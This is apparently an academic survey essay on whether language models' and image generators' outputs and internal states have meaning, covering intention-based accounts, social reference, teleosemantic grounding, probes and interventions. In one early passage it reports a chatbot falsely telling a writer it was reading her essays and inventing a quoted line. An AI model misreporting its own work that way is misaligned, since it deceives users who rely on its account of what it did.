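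This view resembles Jin's, on which an output stays unconnected to reality until people interpret it, but it leaves readers even less to interpret. A driver can misread a road sign because the authorities fixed its meaning for everyone. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that someone who took the chatbot's "bat" to be sports equipment rather than a flying mammal would not, strictly speaking, have misunderstood the answer, because it had no meaning to misunderstand. That is hard to believe, since it seems much more natural to say that the reader got the sentence wrong.

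Stone and Stojnić make a similar point using a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It promised to read and judge them as an editor would, and it called the first one "a stunning piece", though it had not retrieved the text. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied that it was reading "every word" and quoted a line about Instagram that she had never written. Guinzburg and her readers were appalled because these claims were false. Only something meaningful can be false, so anyone who makes this criticism assumes that ChatGPT's sentences meant something.

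Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a reply, since they describe such errors as sentences that are false "on their most natural interpretation". On this view, a critic could say that ChatGPT produced strings that readers were bound to take as false claims about reading. Stone and Stojnić find such paraphrases cumbersome, and fear that the same treatment would make the meaning of much human speech an illusion, beginning with the doctor's instruction. The case of the essays therefore doesn't prove that chatbots' outputs have meaning, but it shows how much ordinary criticism of chatbots someone has to reword to deny it.

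### Whether words need a speaker's intention

Stone and Stojnić present the dispute as a choice among three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Chatbots' outputs are meaningful.
2. Outputs are meaningful only if whatever produces them has communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Stone and Stojnić report that the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever now reject the third and hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with people. Stone and Stojnić object that this view does not explain what a communicative intention could be in such a system. They themselves reject the second claim, for people as well as machines.

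Their evidence comes from slips of the tongue. In standard psychological models of speech, a concept activates an entry in the speaker's mental dictionary, and activation spreads to related entries. The most active entry triggers the processes that produce grammar and sound. Sometimes this is the wrong entry, and a person who intends to say "tennis racket" says "tennis bat". She has produced the word "bat", whatever she intended. Likewise, a quiz contestant who means to say "cats" but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae" has said something false and loses the point.

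Stone and Stojnić conclude that which word a system has used depends on which entry the mechanism selected and on that entry's history. The "racket" used in tennis goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the "racket" that means noise began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound. Once a system has selected a word, that word has its conventional meaning. This also explains Sita's mistake at the window. The entry for the animal produced her word, so her sentence was about an animal and was false. Her intention and the selection agree, so we can't tell from her case which of them matters.

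Someone who thinks that producing words requires intentions could answer that slips happen to people who are already trying to speak English. Such slips show that a speaker need not intend each word, but not that something with no intentions at all could produce words. Stone and Stojnić compare a chatbot with a chess program. The program doesn't intend to follow the rules of chess, but people readily call its outputs chess moves because its designers built it to conform to those rules. The comparison works well for words with settled meanings.

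It is less clear for pronouns. "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" has two readings. If the second event was a result of the first, Liz poked Phil; if the sentence lists two similar events, she poked Stanley. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language, not guesses about intentions, link each of these relations between clauses to its own reading. They point to "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear this as a mistake about Reagan, even though "her" could refer to Thatcher. But such a rule picks out a referent only once the relation between the clauses is settled. Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that models separate word senses, but no similar evidence for these relations. Where a chatbot's text allows both readings, perhaps nothing determines which is correct. That would leave some outputs ambiguous, but it would not make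 all of them meaningless.

### Borrowing from a community

The social account of reference explains how people can use a word to refer to something they know almost nothing about. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine Luke, whose entire knowledge of the mathematician Peano comes from one sentence, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke texts the claim to a friend, he says something false about Peano, even though his only belief about Peano is true of Gödel. The name refers to Peano because Luke picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano himself. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to refer to elms, partly because they defer to experts.

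If this is right, the octopus that knew only messages may still have been able to refer to coconuts, because the words in the messages already had a history. Mandelkern and Linzen think the main question about a language model is whether it belongs to the linguistic community. They reject the demand that members have substantial intentions, but leave open whether members need a "thin" intention to use words as others do, which even small children presumably have. They also leave open whether models have this thin intention.

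Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an example from Saul Kripke, in which someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. The name now refers to the aardvark, which they attribute to the owner's intention. Others explain the difference in reference without appealing to intentions. Stone and Stojnić treat the aardvark's name as a new word with an old spelling. Millière and Buckner summarize two further proposals. Koch (2025), in *Babbling stochastic parrots?*, argues that a model's design, which makes it reproduce existing patterns of use, plays the role that intentions play in people. Pepp (2025), in *Reference without intentions in large language models*, holds that mechanical repetition can pass on a name's reference.

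Shared names are harder to explain. In a 2021 book, Cappelen and Dever proposed that a name used by a system refers to the dominant causal source of the information the system received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that millions of men are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of a model's information about that name, a chatbot that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This is a serious problem for a theory that permanently ties each name to a single source. But a bank clerk who answers the same customer takes the name from the customer's own use of it. A chatbot could do the same, provided that its processing keeps the customer distinct from the boxer.

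### The copier comparison

A photocopier has no intentions, yet its copies are meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask whether a language model's outputs could inherit meaning in the same way. The difficulty is that models produce sentences nobody has written before. A program that copied single words at random from human texts might by chance produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald hold that the string would not be meaningful, even though each word would be. But a program that takes that sentence and replaces the name with "Barack Obama" produces a new sentence that is false but meaningful, because the process reliably preserves the sentence's structure. They suggest that language models preserve intelligibility, in that models trained on intelligible text produce intelligible text, while models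 trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, but only because the photocopier preserves what Carson meant. They deny that language models preserve meaning, and ask us to imagine a community that writes exactly the same sentences as English speakers but means wildly different things by them. A model trained on this community's texts would have the same internal numbers and produce the same outputs as one trained on English speakers' texts. They conclude that language models respond to statistical patterns and not to meaning.

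A photocopier also fails this test. If Carson had written in the other language, the photocopier would have produced identical pages, but they would have meant something else because the original would have. So a device can pass on meaning without detecting it. The remaining objection is that a copier reproduces whole texts while a model recombines pieces of them, but the sentence about Obama suggests that meaning can survive this.

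Inheritance can't explain names that a model invents. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up a new name for them and state facts about them. It produced the name "Marion Starlight" and said that its bearer served on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction against the Terror. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though presumably no one had ever used it for him. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the designers', the user's or the reader's intentions could supply the reference. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* favours the designers' intentions as the source of reference for names in general. But if one team built a model to measure how probable sentences are and another built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful names.

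Lederman and Mahowald note that the simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre. On the view that a system has intentions whenever they explain its behaviour well enough, this is some evidence that the model has intentions. Their account of inherited meaning does not depend on the producer's intentions, and their discussion of invented names gives a reason to doubt that models lack intentions.

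Stone and Stojnić think no intention is necessary here either. They say that if a friend played the same game with the revolutionary Paul Barras in mind, but got the facts wrong and described Robespierre, her text would still be about Robespierre. This is doubtful, because Luke's description fitted Gödel even though he was talking about Peano, and one could equally say that the friend was talking about Barras and was wrong about him. Intentions are probably hardest to do without when a name is invented.

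### Words have more to fall back on than pictures

On the social account, the sentence about Madrid is connected to the city by the generations who used the name, not by the person reading the screen. This satisfies premise 4 of the general argument, which requires that people make the connection. But the sentence would be about Madrid even if the user closed the window before reading it, which contradicts Jin's claim that outputs are not about anything until someone interprets them. *Technohybridism* (2026) asks how a community's usage changes once models' outputs become part of it. If it does change, models will help shape the conventions that their own sentences rely on.

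Pictures of particular things have much less support from public convention. If a chatbot's answer about the French Revolution includes "Marat died at his desk", the sentence is false whatever the user was thinking of, whereas the generated picture of him at his desk was wrong only because of what the user meant. Public convention rarely ties a face or a posture to one individual as it does a name, so a picture's standard of correctness usually has to come from somewhere else. Exceptions include the painters' convention that a saint holding keys is Peter.

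Sentences can depend on context much as pictures do. "The cup is on the book" does not specify which cup is meant. The contrast is therefore mainly between representations that include a name, or something that works like one, and those that do not.

### The same sentences from different machines

Stone and Stojnić imagine three systems that could have produced Guinzburg's conversation word for word. In the first, human workers secretly write the replies at great speed. The second finds relevant passages in a store of texts and stitches them together with simple rules for paraphrase. The third is the actual network. On their account, the sentences mean the same in all three cases, so a critic can call "I am actually reading them" false without finding out which system produced it. For the same reason, a reader can't tell from the sentences' meaning whether anything inside the system represents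 an essay. The human workers can think about Guinzburg's writing, but the second system is stipulated to be mindless and might contain only strings and rules for rearranging them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion would not show that a model represents nothing. Like Cummins's chess program, the model might have states with content, in this case about cities, even if its outputs described nothing.

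Stone and Stojnić's account does require a machine's internal state to select one of two words spelled "racket", the one for tennis equipment or the one for noise. But a state can distinguish them by the words that appear near them, such as "serve" and "fault" for the first and "din" for the second. Millière and Buckner report converging evidence that models represent grammatical features of text, but they treat whether models represent anything outside language as a further question. A state that marks "racket" as a tennis word may be about how people use the word rather than about rackets.

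## How a machine's internal states could be about the world

A state that marks "racket" as a tennis word carries information about English, and perhaps about tennis. Premise 3 of the general argument is that nothing in a machine's training or operation determines what such a state is about. Philosophers have tried for decades to explain how brain states can be about things without an interpreter, and most of their explanations appeal to a state's causes and the reasons it has survived. A machine's states also have causes and a history, so if one of these explanations is right, premise 3 may be false of some machines.

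### Why smoke is never wrong

Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes smoke, so the two usually occur together. Neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, carry information about edges in a similar way, because light from an edge sets off a chain of events that makes them fire. Coelho Mollo and Millière call such links causal-informational relations and treat them as one ingredient of content. Content must have other ingredients too, because every effect carries information about its cause. A theory of content based only on these relations would imply that puddles represent rain, and would explain nothing special about minds.

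We could narrow the theory by requiring that a system use the information, but this wouldn't explain error. A hiker who sees smoke and turns back is using it as a sign of fire, and later stages of the visual system use the firing in V1 to find the outlines of things. But if smoke from a theatre's smoke machine drifts into the street and a passer-by calls the fire brigade, the mistake is the passer-by's, not the smoke's. This is a case of what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) says any theory of representation must solve. If a state means whatever causes it, each apparent error only adds to the list of things it means, as with the white wall under the hidden red lamp.

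Selection-based theories solve this by appealing to history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, and that is partly why hearts still exist. Because it has this function, a heart that stops pumping has failed. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Karen Neander developed this idea into a theory of content called teleosemantics. Natural selection preserved the neurons in V1 because they fired at edges, so they have the function of indicating edges. In the Kanizsa illusion, three black discs with wedges cut out make people see a white triangle whose sides are mostly missing. Neurons in V1 can fire for the missing sides, and because their function is to indicate edges, they then misrepresent an edge as being there.

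An internal state can represent something even if it is wrong most of the time. In the 2023 draft of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that prey animals may often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does far less harm than a missed predator. If a state represented whatever usually causes it, the alarm would mean "rustling grass". On a selection-based theory, it can still mean "predator", because the few true alarms kept the animal's ancestors alive.

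### Flies, pellets and small dark things

In the standard example, certain cells in a frog's eye fire when a fly crosses its view, and the frog snaps at the fly. It will also snap at a small metal pellet. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, gives the usual explanation that frogs whose cells misfired at shadows or pellets went hungry, so the cells' function is to indicate prey and they misrepresent the pellet.

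But the same history also fits the view that the state is about small dark moving things. Where frogs evolved, nearly every small dark moving thing was an edible insect, so frogs that snapped at flies were also snapping at small dark moving things. Fodor concluded that natural selection cannot settle which of the two the state is about. If it is about small dark moving things, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no error, because the pellet is small, dark and moving.

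Millikan determines what a state represents by looking at what uses it. A frog's stomach benefits only if the frog catches food, so on her account the state means roughly "food here" and is false when a pellet triggers it. Neander looks instead at what the detector is sensitive to. The frog's cells respond to size, darkness and movement, not to nutritional value, and biologists explain the frog's vision in those terms. On Neander's account, the frog represents the pellet correctly even though it isn't food, but would misrepresent if a damaged cell fired when nothing was moving.

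A third description is that the state is about a small dark patch moving across the frog's retina. Few philosophers accept this, because the frog has to aim its tongue at something in front of it, and the patch is useful only as a sign of that thing. The corresponding description of an image generator, that its states are about patterns of pixels, is much harder to dismiss.

### Five kinds of grounding and two conditions

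In the version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* that appeared in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière apply selection-based theories to language models. They begin by separating five things that people mean by "grounding", using a system's representation of the word "dog" as the example:

- Referential grounding connects the representation to dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to sensory or motor representations, such as a mental image of a dog.
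- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- Communicative grounding happens when two speakers adjust to each other until they use "dog" for the same concept.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to stored facts about dogs, for example in a database.

Of the five kinds of grounding that Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish, only the first, referential grounding, connects a representation to the world. The other four connect it to further representations, or to speakers whose own representations already have content. For example, Harnad proposed tying the word "horse" to learned visual features so that its meaning would not depend only on other words, but something still has to make those features about horses. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow a partial exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they license.

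Their two conditions for referential grounding are that an internal state

1. stands in an appropriate causal-informational relation to something in the world, and
2. has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

According to their later post, a state meets the second condition if evolution, learning or training selected it because carrying the information helped the system persist or reproduce. "Persist" applies only loosely to training, which changes the numbers in a network and doesn't kill or breed anything.

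A language model can meet the first condition through text. It has never touched a cup, but it learned from sentences written by people who have. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* traces the chain from things in the world to what people do, then to language and training data, and finally to the numbers in the model. People rely on long chains too. Most have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others told them about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that language models, unlike animals, depend on such chains for everything.

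Text carries some kinds of information better than others. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,400 words. Models trained only on text matched the human ratings less well on features tied to the senses and movement than on other features. So a text-trained model may have internal states that carry information about what cups are for, but little about how a warm cup feels in the hand.

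The second condition is harder to meet, because a language model's initial training rewards it for predicting the next piece of text. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on later training. Developers have the model write several answers to the same question, and workers rank the answers by standards that include truthfulness. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and the developers adjust the first model to score well by those predictions. If the question is about the capital of Spain, answers that name Madrid rank above answers that name Barcelona. An internal state that carries the right information therefore survives training because it carries that information. If the finished chatbot answers "Barcelona", it fails by a standard that depends on facts about Spain.

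Researchers disagree about whether this later training makes a difference. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, classifies theories partly by whether they attribute meaning to plain language models, to chatbots trained on feedback, or to both. His distinctions allow 16 positions, but he finds that only five have been defended. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where keeping track of the board helps a model predict the next move.

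### A recording of whole lives

In their 2023 draft, Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to argue against the view that a model needs sights and sounds, rather than better training on text. They imagine a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person sees, hears and feels, and every movement they make. Millions of people wear one from birth. Engineers cut the recordings into short clips, perhaps five seconds long, and train a network to predict the next clip from the previous ones. The network could continue anyone's recording so convincingly that nobody could tell the continuation from a real one.

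This network would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anything could. It would link its representation of the word "cup" to the sight of cups, the sound of people saying "cup" and the movements of a hand lifting a cup. Yet, like a language model, it has never encountered a cup, and it learned by predicting the next item in a sequence that people's lives produced. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that sensory data does not determine whether a system has referential grounding, although such data contains far more information about the world than text does.

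A reader who feels sure that the network's states are about cups could conclude instead that predicting rich enough recordings is sufficient for states to be about the world. That would support crediting image generators with content, since photographs are also recordings. But the feeling may come from imagining living through the clips, and the network only predicts them.

### Scenes or patterns of pixels

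An image generator easily meets the first condition. Real cups reflected light into the cameras that took its training photographs, so its connection to cups is more direct than one that passes through people's sentences.

The second condition is the difficult one. In training, the network receives a photograph with noise added, predicts the noise, and is scored only on how close its prediction is to the actual noise. Two training photographs, one of a cup and one of a life-size poster of the same cup, could have lighting so well matched that the files are identical. The same prediction would then get the same score for both, though one scene contains a cup and the other only paper. Training therefore doesn't penalise the network for misrepresenting a scene if it predicts the noise correctly.

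A frog that snapped only at pellets would starve, so its ancestors' survival depended on something beyond the retina. Millikan asks what had to be the case for a state to do its job. For the image generator, by contrast, the answer seems to be that certain pixels had to have certain values. Asking what the state is sensitive to probably gives the same answer, because the network receives only captions and pixels.

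Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion about CLIP, whose text encoder many image generators use. CLIP learned from both pictures and text, but they consider it a poor candidate for referential grounding because its training could not give its states functions that involve the world. So in these generators, the case that the text encoder's states have content is no stronger than the case that the states of the component that removes the noise do.

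The tentative argument about board games can still be extended to scenes. In the picture of the cup on the book, a lamp on the left causes both a highlight on the cup's left side and a shadow to its right. A state that varied with the direction of the light would help the network clean up both regions, so training would tend to preserve it. The same state would help with pictures of faces, cars and trees. The pixels in these pictures have little in common except that the light in each scene came from the left, so "light from the left" explains the state's usefulness better than an endless list of pixel patterns does. If a single state helped with such different pictures, the pixel reading would start to resemble the view that the frog's state is about its retina, even though a defender could insist that the pixel patterns, however long the list, are what the training scored.

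When a network is trained on human ratings, it succeeds by producing pictures that people rate highly, rather than by matching one list of numbers to another. Developers can show people several pictures for the same prompt, record which ones they prefer and adjust the network towards those. Which internal states training preserves then depends largely on what the raters judge. If they choose the prettiest picture, training may preserve states that track glossiness. If they judge whether the picture shows a red cup on a blue book, training will preserve a state that keeps the cup above the book, because that state helps to produce pictures in which people see that arrangement.

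A picture of a cup that someone requests on a whim has no particular cup as its target, whereas the chatbot's answer about Madrid is true or false because of facts about Spain. But the raters' judgments of the picture do depend on how cups generally look, so an internal state of the image generator could come to be about that. A state could also be about the picture in progress. Suppose that halfway through the denoising, a state marks one patch as the place for the cup, and later passes draw a bucket there. The state was wrong about that region of the image, not about an actual cup.

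Developers may also use ratings to adjust only the denoiser, leaving the text encoder and the autoencoder unchanged. Only the denoiser's states then gain the new history. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components of an AI system may acquire content through different histories. If so, the question "Does the generator represent the cup?" has no single answer.

So on selection-based theories, premise 3 is probably false of a chatbot trained for factual accuracy. The premise is more plausible for a generator that has learned only to remove noise.

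### Whether the standard is borrowed

Cojocariu accepts that training selects some of a language model's internal states over others, but denies that this gives the model its own connection to the world. Training rewards suitable language, whereas the frog's detector survived because it helped frogs catch food. The frog that has the internal state is also the one that eats or starves. When a chatbot is trained, the standard comes from a separate system, a human rater who compares a sentence with her own beliefs. The model receives only a number that makes similar sentences more or less likely. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world comes from its raters.

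This is true of how the model's states came about, but a state that people helped produce need not depend on them for its interpretation. A road sign's meaning changes if people decide to read it differently. By contrast, if every rater vanished the day after training ended, the state that carries information about Madrid would still carry it, and would still have survived training because it did. Children likewise learn about poisons from adults' corrections, not from being poisoned. Cojocariu would reply that a child has encountered cats and hot stoves before she learns the words for them. The model has not, but this difference doesn't explain how the child's thoughts can be about arsenic, which she has never encountered.

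Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's cells stop firing when the fly leaves, whereas a language model's state for "fire" was partly caused by past fires but doesn't respond to present ones. He imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their language soon adapts, because "outside" now means a lethal near-vacuum, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone retrains it on what they have written. Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars. But such a map still represents Earth, and it would mislead a settler because its content doesn't fit Mars. People can also think about Napoleon even though their thoughts are not causally coupled to him.

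A more serious problem is that training rewards the answers raters approve of, whether or not they are true. If most raters believe Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will favour "Sydney" over "Canberra". Raters usually approve of true answers, but a critic could still say that the chatbot's states are about what raters believe. Instructing the raters to check their facts would help, though they could still be persuaded to accept a falsehood, whereas an animal's ability to digest something doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Training that compared the answers with measurements instead of opinions would avoid the problem. For pictures, approval is closer to the right standard, since whether a picture shows a cup plausibly depends in part on whether people can see one in it.

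Part of the disagreement is about the word "grounding". For Cojocariu, organisms achieve grounding through experience, and a cat that tracks a mouse is connected to the mouse without representing it. He reports that language models' vectors for a word form tighter clusters when the word describes a particular encounter ("the dog jumped onto the couch") than when it makes a general point ("dogs are social animals"). He takes this to be a trace of the speakers' experience, and holds that the model has none of its own. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that the model has experience. They point out that neurons in the primary visual cortex can represent edges without knowing anything about them, so a system could lack what Cojocariu calls grounding and still have states that represent something.

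### The oven controller

Wojciech Kryszak, a reader who commented on the post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, asked how their account distinguishes a language model from a PID controller, a simple device that can keep an oven at a set temperature. If e is the gap between the temperature the cook wants and the one the sensor reports, the controller sets the heating power to

P = a·e + b·(the sum of e over time) + c·(the rate at which e is changing).

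An engineer tunes the weights a, b and c until the oven stays close to the target temperature. The running sum carries information about how far the oven has been from the target and for how long, and the engineer keeps the settings that make good use of that information, so both conditions seem to hold. When the sensor sticks, the running sum misrepresents the oven's temperature history.

One could reply that the controller has only derived content, because an engineer chose each quantity for a purpose, as the owners of the drinks machine chose which coin it should accept. Nobody chose the features inside a language model. But engineers can also let a program try thousands of settings for the controller and keep whichever works best, and it would be odd if the running sum acquired original content just because a program, rather than the engineer, had selected the settings.

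It seems better to admit that the controller represents the oven, in the modest way that a fuel gauge represents a tank. But if devices this simple have representational content, showing that a network's states have some is less of an achievement than it sounded.

Teleosemantics doesn't say exactly where content begins. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that the theory explains what determines the content of a system's states but assumes that the system already makes organised use of them. Later parts of an image generator use the states that earlier parts produce, so the theory can be applied to it. It is less clear how organised the use has to be, which matters for cases like the oven controller.

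### Swampman and copied weights

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The strike reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, rearranges the tree's molecules into an exact copy of him. This copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and appears to write philosophy there. Swampman has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so on a selection-based theory his states are about nothing, at least at first. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that a newly created Swampman would not immediately have settled content.

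A machine version of the lightning case replaces the lightning with a random number generator. The version of Stable Diffusion described earlier has 1.1 billion adjustable numbers. If each takes up 16 bits, the generator has one chance in 2 to the power of 17.6 billion of producing the same file. If it did, the resulting program would draw the same cup on the same book for the same prompt, but no training would have preserved any of its states. If the trained network's states have content, the theory implies that the random program's states have none, even though no test of the two programs could tell them apart.

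Many people find it hard to believe that two programs with the same internal workings could differ in whether they represent something just because their histories differ, since the same workings seem to call for the same explanation. A defender of this view can answer that some properties do depend on history. For example, a perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery if it didn't come from the mint. But people have a reason to care where banknotes come from, and it is less obvious why someone explaining how a program draws cups should care whether its numbers came from training or from luck.

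*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a kind of error that seems not to depend on a network's history. Suppose a network almost perfectly matches a simple circuit that reports whether two shapes are the same. For a few pairs of different shapes, though, part of the network enters the state that usually accompanies matching shapes. It is natural to say that the network is misrepresenting these shapes as the same, and the error helps to explain its wrong answer. A duplicate of the network that arose by chance, without any training, would make the same error. But a network may almost match several circuits, and an output that is wrong relative to one may be right relative to another. Something has to favour one circuit over the rest, and the network's training history is an obvious candidate.

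Copied weights differ from weights that arise by chance because they inherit the original model's history. When someone downloads a trained model, the copy has its numbers because the original had them, and the original had them because training preserved them. A tadpole inherits its ancestors' history in much the same way. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly say that a robot containing a language model may inherit whatever referential grounding the model already had.

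### Robots that learn from what happens

A system can inherit content from a language model without gaining any from its body. In SayCan, a system from 2022, a language model broke instructions down into simple actions and a robot carried them out. The engineers didn't train the language model any further on whether the actions succeeded, so a failed grasp left the model unchanged. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the body added nothing to the grounding of the model's states.

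Newer models, including Google's RT-2 and Gemini Robotics and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence, combine perception, language and movement in a single network. Engineers train them on camera images, instructions, the robot's joint positions and records of its movements. If such a robot is asked to lift the red cup off the blue book, a state that carries information about where the cup is will help it close its gripper in the right place. Training therefore tends to preserve that state because of what it indicates about the cup. If the state places the cup ten centimetres from its actual position, the robot grasps at nothing, and it has misrepresented the location of a particular cup on a particular desk.

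The strength of this case depends on how training measures success. If the robot is scored only on how closely it copies recorded movements, it is unclear whether its internal state is about the cup or about what the demonstrator's arm did next. If it is scored on whether the cup leaves the book, a perfectly copied movement earns nothing when the cup is in a different place. Such a robot is much closer to the frog than a chatbot is, and much of Cojocariu's objection doesn't apply to it. Engineers still decide that lifting the cup counts as success, but whether the cup has left the book doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. However, the robot doesn't need the cup as a frog needs a fly, and that difference would still matter to Cojocariu.

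### Content that matches no human concept

A network's states could be about the world without being about familiar things such as cups and books. Training preserves whatever distinctions reduce the network's error, and people may not have words for them. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the content of such states may be partly or wholly "alien", even though people produced all the training data.

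The frog's state may not exactly fit any human description, such as "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". Similarly, an image generator might have a state that responds to shiny curved surfaces at about table height, whether they belong to cups, doorknobs or spoons. In Wasielewski's picture of the trick-or-treaters, which mixed Halloween with Christmas, the program may have relied on a state for festive clothing in general rather than a separate one for each holiday. This is only a guess, but it would explain the orange reindeer suit.

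The content might also be spread over many states. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* criticises the view that reference is a link between one expression and one object. It proposes that a name such as "Paris" works through a profile of descriptions, distinctions and corrections, which helps people tell the French city from the one in Texas. In a network, such a profile would have to be distributed over many numbers, some of which also belong to other profiles. A researcher who found no single state for cups therefore could not conclude that the network doesn't represent them.

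Finding a state that responds to cups wouldn't show that the state is about cups, since it might respond equally well to jugs or to a caption that mentions tea. To learn what the state is about, a researcher would have to find out what else activates it and how changing it affects the picture the machine produces.

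## What experiments find inside image and language models

To find out whether an image generator represents a cup on a book, researchers can examine the numbers it computes while producing the picture. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that anyone with access to a network can read these numbers exactly and change any of them at any step. Biologists cannot do this with a brain. But the numbers are not labeled, so researchers still have to work out which of them, if any, represent the cup.

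### Information, use and error

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for language models, which apply just as well to image generators. They concern activations, the numbers that a network computes for a particular input. A pattern of activations represents a property if

1. it carries information about the property,
2. the system uses that information to perform its task, and
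3. it could misrepresent the property.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures the information that a state R carries about a feature z as

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R),

where H(z) is how uncertain z is and H(z | R) is how uncertain it remains once we know R. Suppose the cup stands to the left of the book in half of a generator's pictures, so that H(z) is 1 bit. If R indicates the correct side 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, and R carries 0.53 bits about the cup's position.

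A state can easily carry information that nothing uses. Yetman notes that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but a driver following the map doesn't use that information. He therefore holds that a state represents a feature only if it helps cause behaviour related to that feature and the behaviour is robust, meaning that small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt it.

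Yetman drops Harding's third criterion. He imagines a map of Toronto that has the highways right and everything else wrong. A driver who keeps to the highways will do as well with it as with an accurate map, so errors in a representation don't always explain failures. This is true, but Harding's criterion requires only that error be possible, and the map meets it because it is wrong about most of the city.

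A good picture doesn't show that a system meets any of these criteria. In another of Yetman's examples, Maha collects her children from school by a route she has never taken. She may have used a map, tried every road, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school. Someone who sees only that she arrives with the children can't tell which. Similarly, a generator might put the cup on the book because it keeps track of where both are, or because most cups in its training pictures were above flat things.

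### What a probe can detect

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property off a network's activations. To test for the cup's position, a researcher could generate several thousand pictures, record the activations h halfway through each one, and label each finished picture 1 if the cup is above the book and 0 if it is below. She then uses most of the pictures to find weights w and a constant b that make

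p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

as close as possible to the labels. This is logistic regression, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives as a common choice. Finally, she tests the probe on the remaining pictures. If it is right about 95% of them, the half-finished computation carries information about where the cup will be.

A powerful probe could compute the arrangement of objects itself instead of reading it from the generator. *Excess Separability* (2026) explains that a sufficiently flexible probe can recover any property that can be computed from the input. The prompt specifies which object is on top, so such a probe could succeed with any set of numbers that preserved the prompt, even if the generator never computed an arrangement. Researchers therefore keep probes simple. They also run control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, where they train the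 same kind of probe on random labels. If the probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, most of its success comes from its own capacity to memorise.

A probe may also detect the wrong property. Yetman describes how Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the activations of the language model LLaMA. The probes classified 72% to 97% of the statements correctly, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions, in some cases to below chance. They had probably detected a property that only correlated with truth in the original sets. In the cup example, a probe might respond to redness in the upper half of the picture, which the researcher could check by including blue cups on red books.

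A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success. *Excess Separability* points out that when a simple probe fails, this shows only that the property can't be read off in a simple way at that point in the network. Another probe, or the network's later layers, might still recover it.

A more basic problem is that researchers choose the properties in advance, which *Beyond Decodability* (2026) lists among the known weaknesses of probes. The generator never receives the label "cup above book". Someone who accepts premise 4 of the general argument, that people connect the output to the world, can say that here too a person made the connection, because the researcher linked the numbers to cups by labelling the pictures and the probe merely stores that link.

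The objection is right that the label comes from the researcher. But the researcher did not create the pattern that the label picks out. If they had, a probe trained on random labels would do equally well on new pictures. A probe can't show whether the generator uses the pattern, however.

### Changing a state to see what happens

An intervention tests this by changing a state and letting the rest of the computation run. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* illustrates the method with a circuit that has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. A component B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ match, B₂ is 1 if A₃ and A₄ match, and the output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ match.

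With the inputs 0, 0, 1, 0, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and C is 0. An experimenter runs the circuit on 0, 0, 1, 1, where B₂ is 1, and copies that value into the run on 0, 0, 1, 0. The output changes to 1. This is what one would predict if the rest of the circuit used B₂ as a representation of whether the second pair matches, and in this run the representation is wrong because the second pair is still 1, 0.

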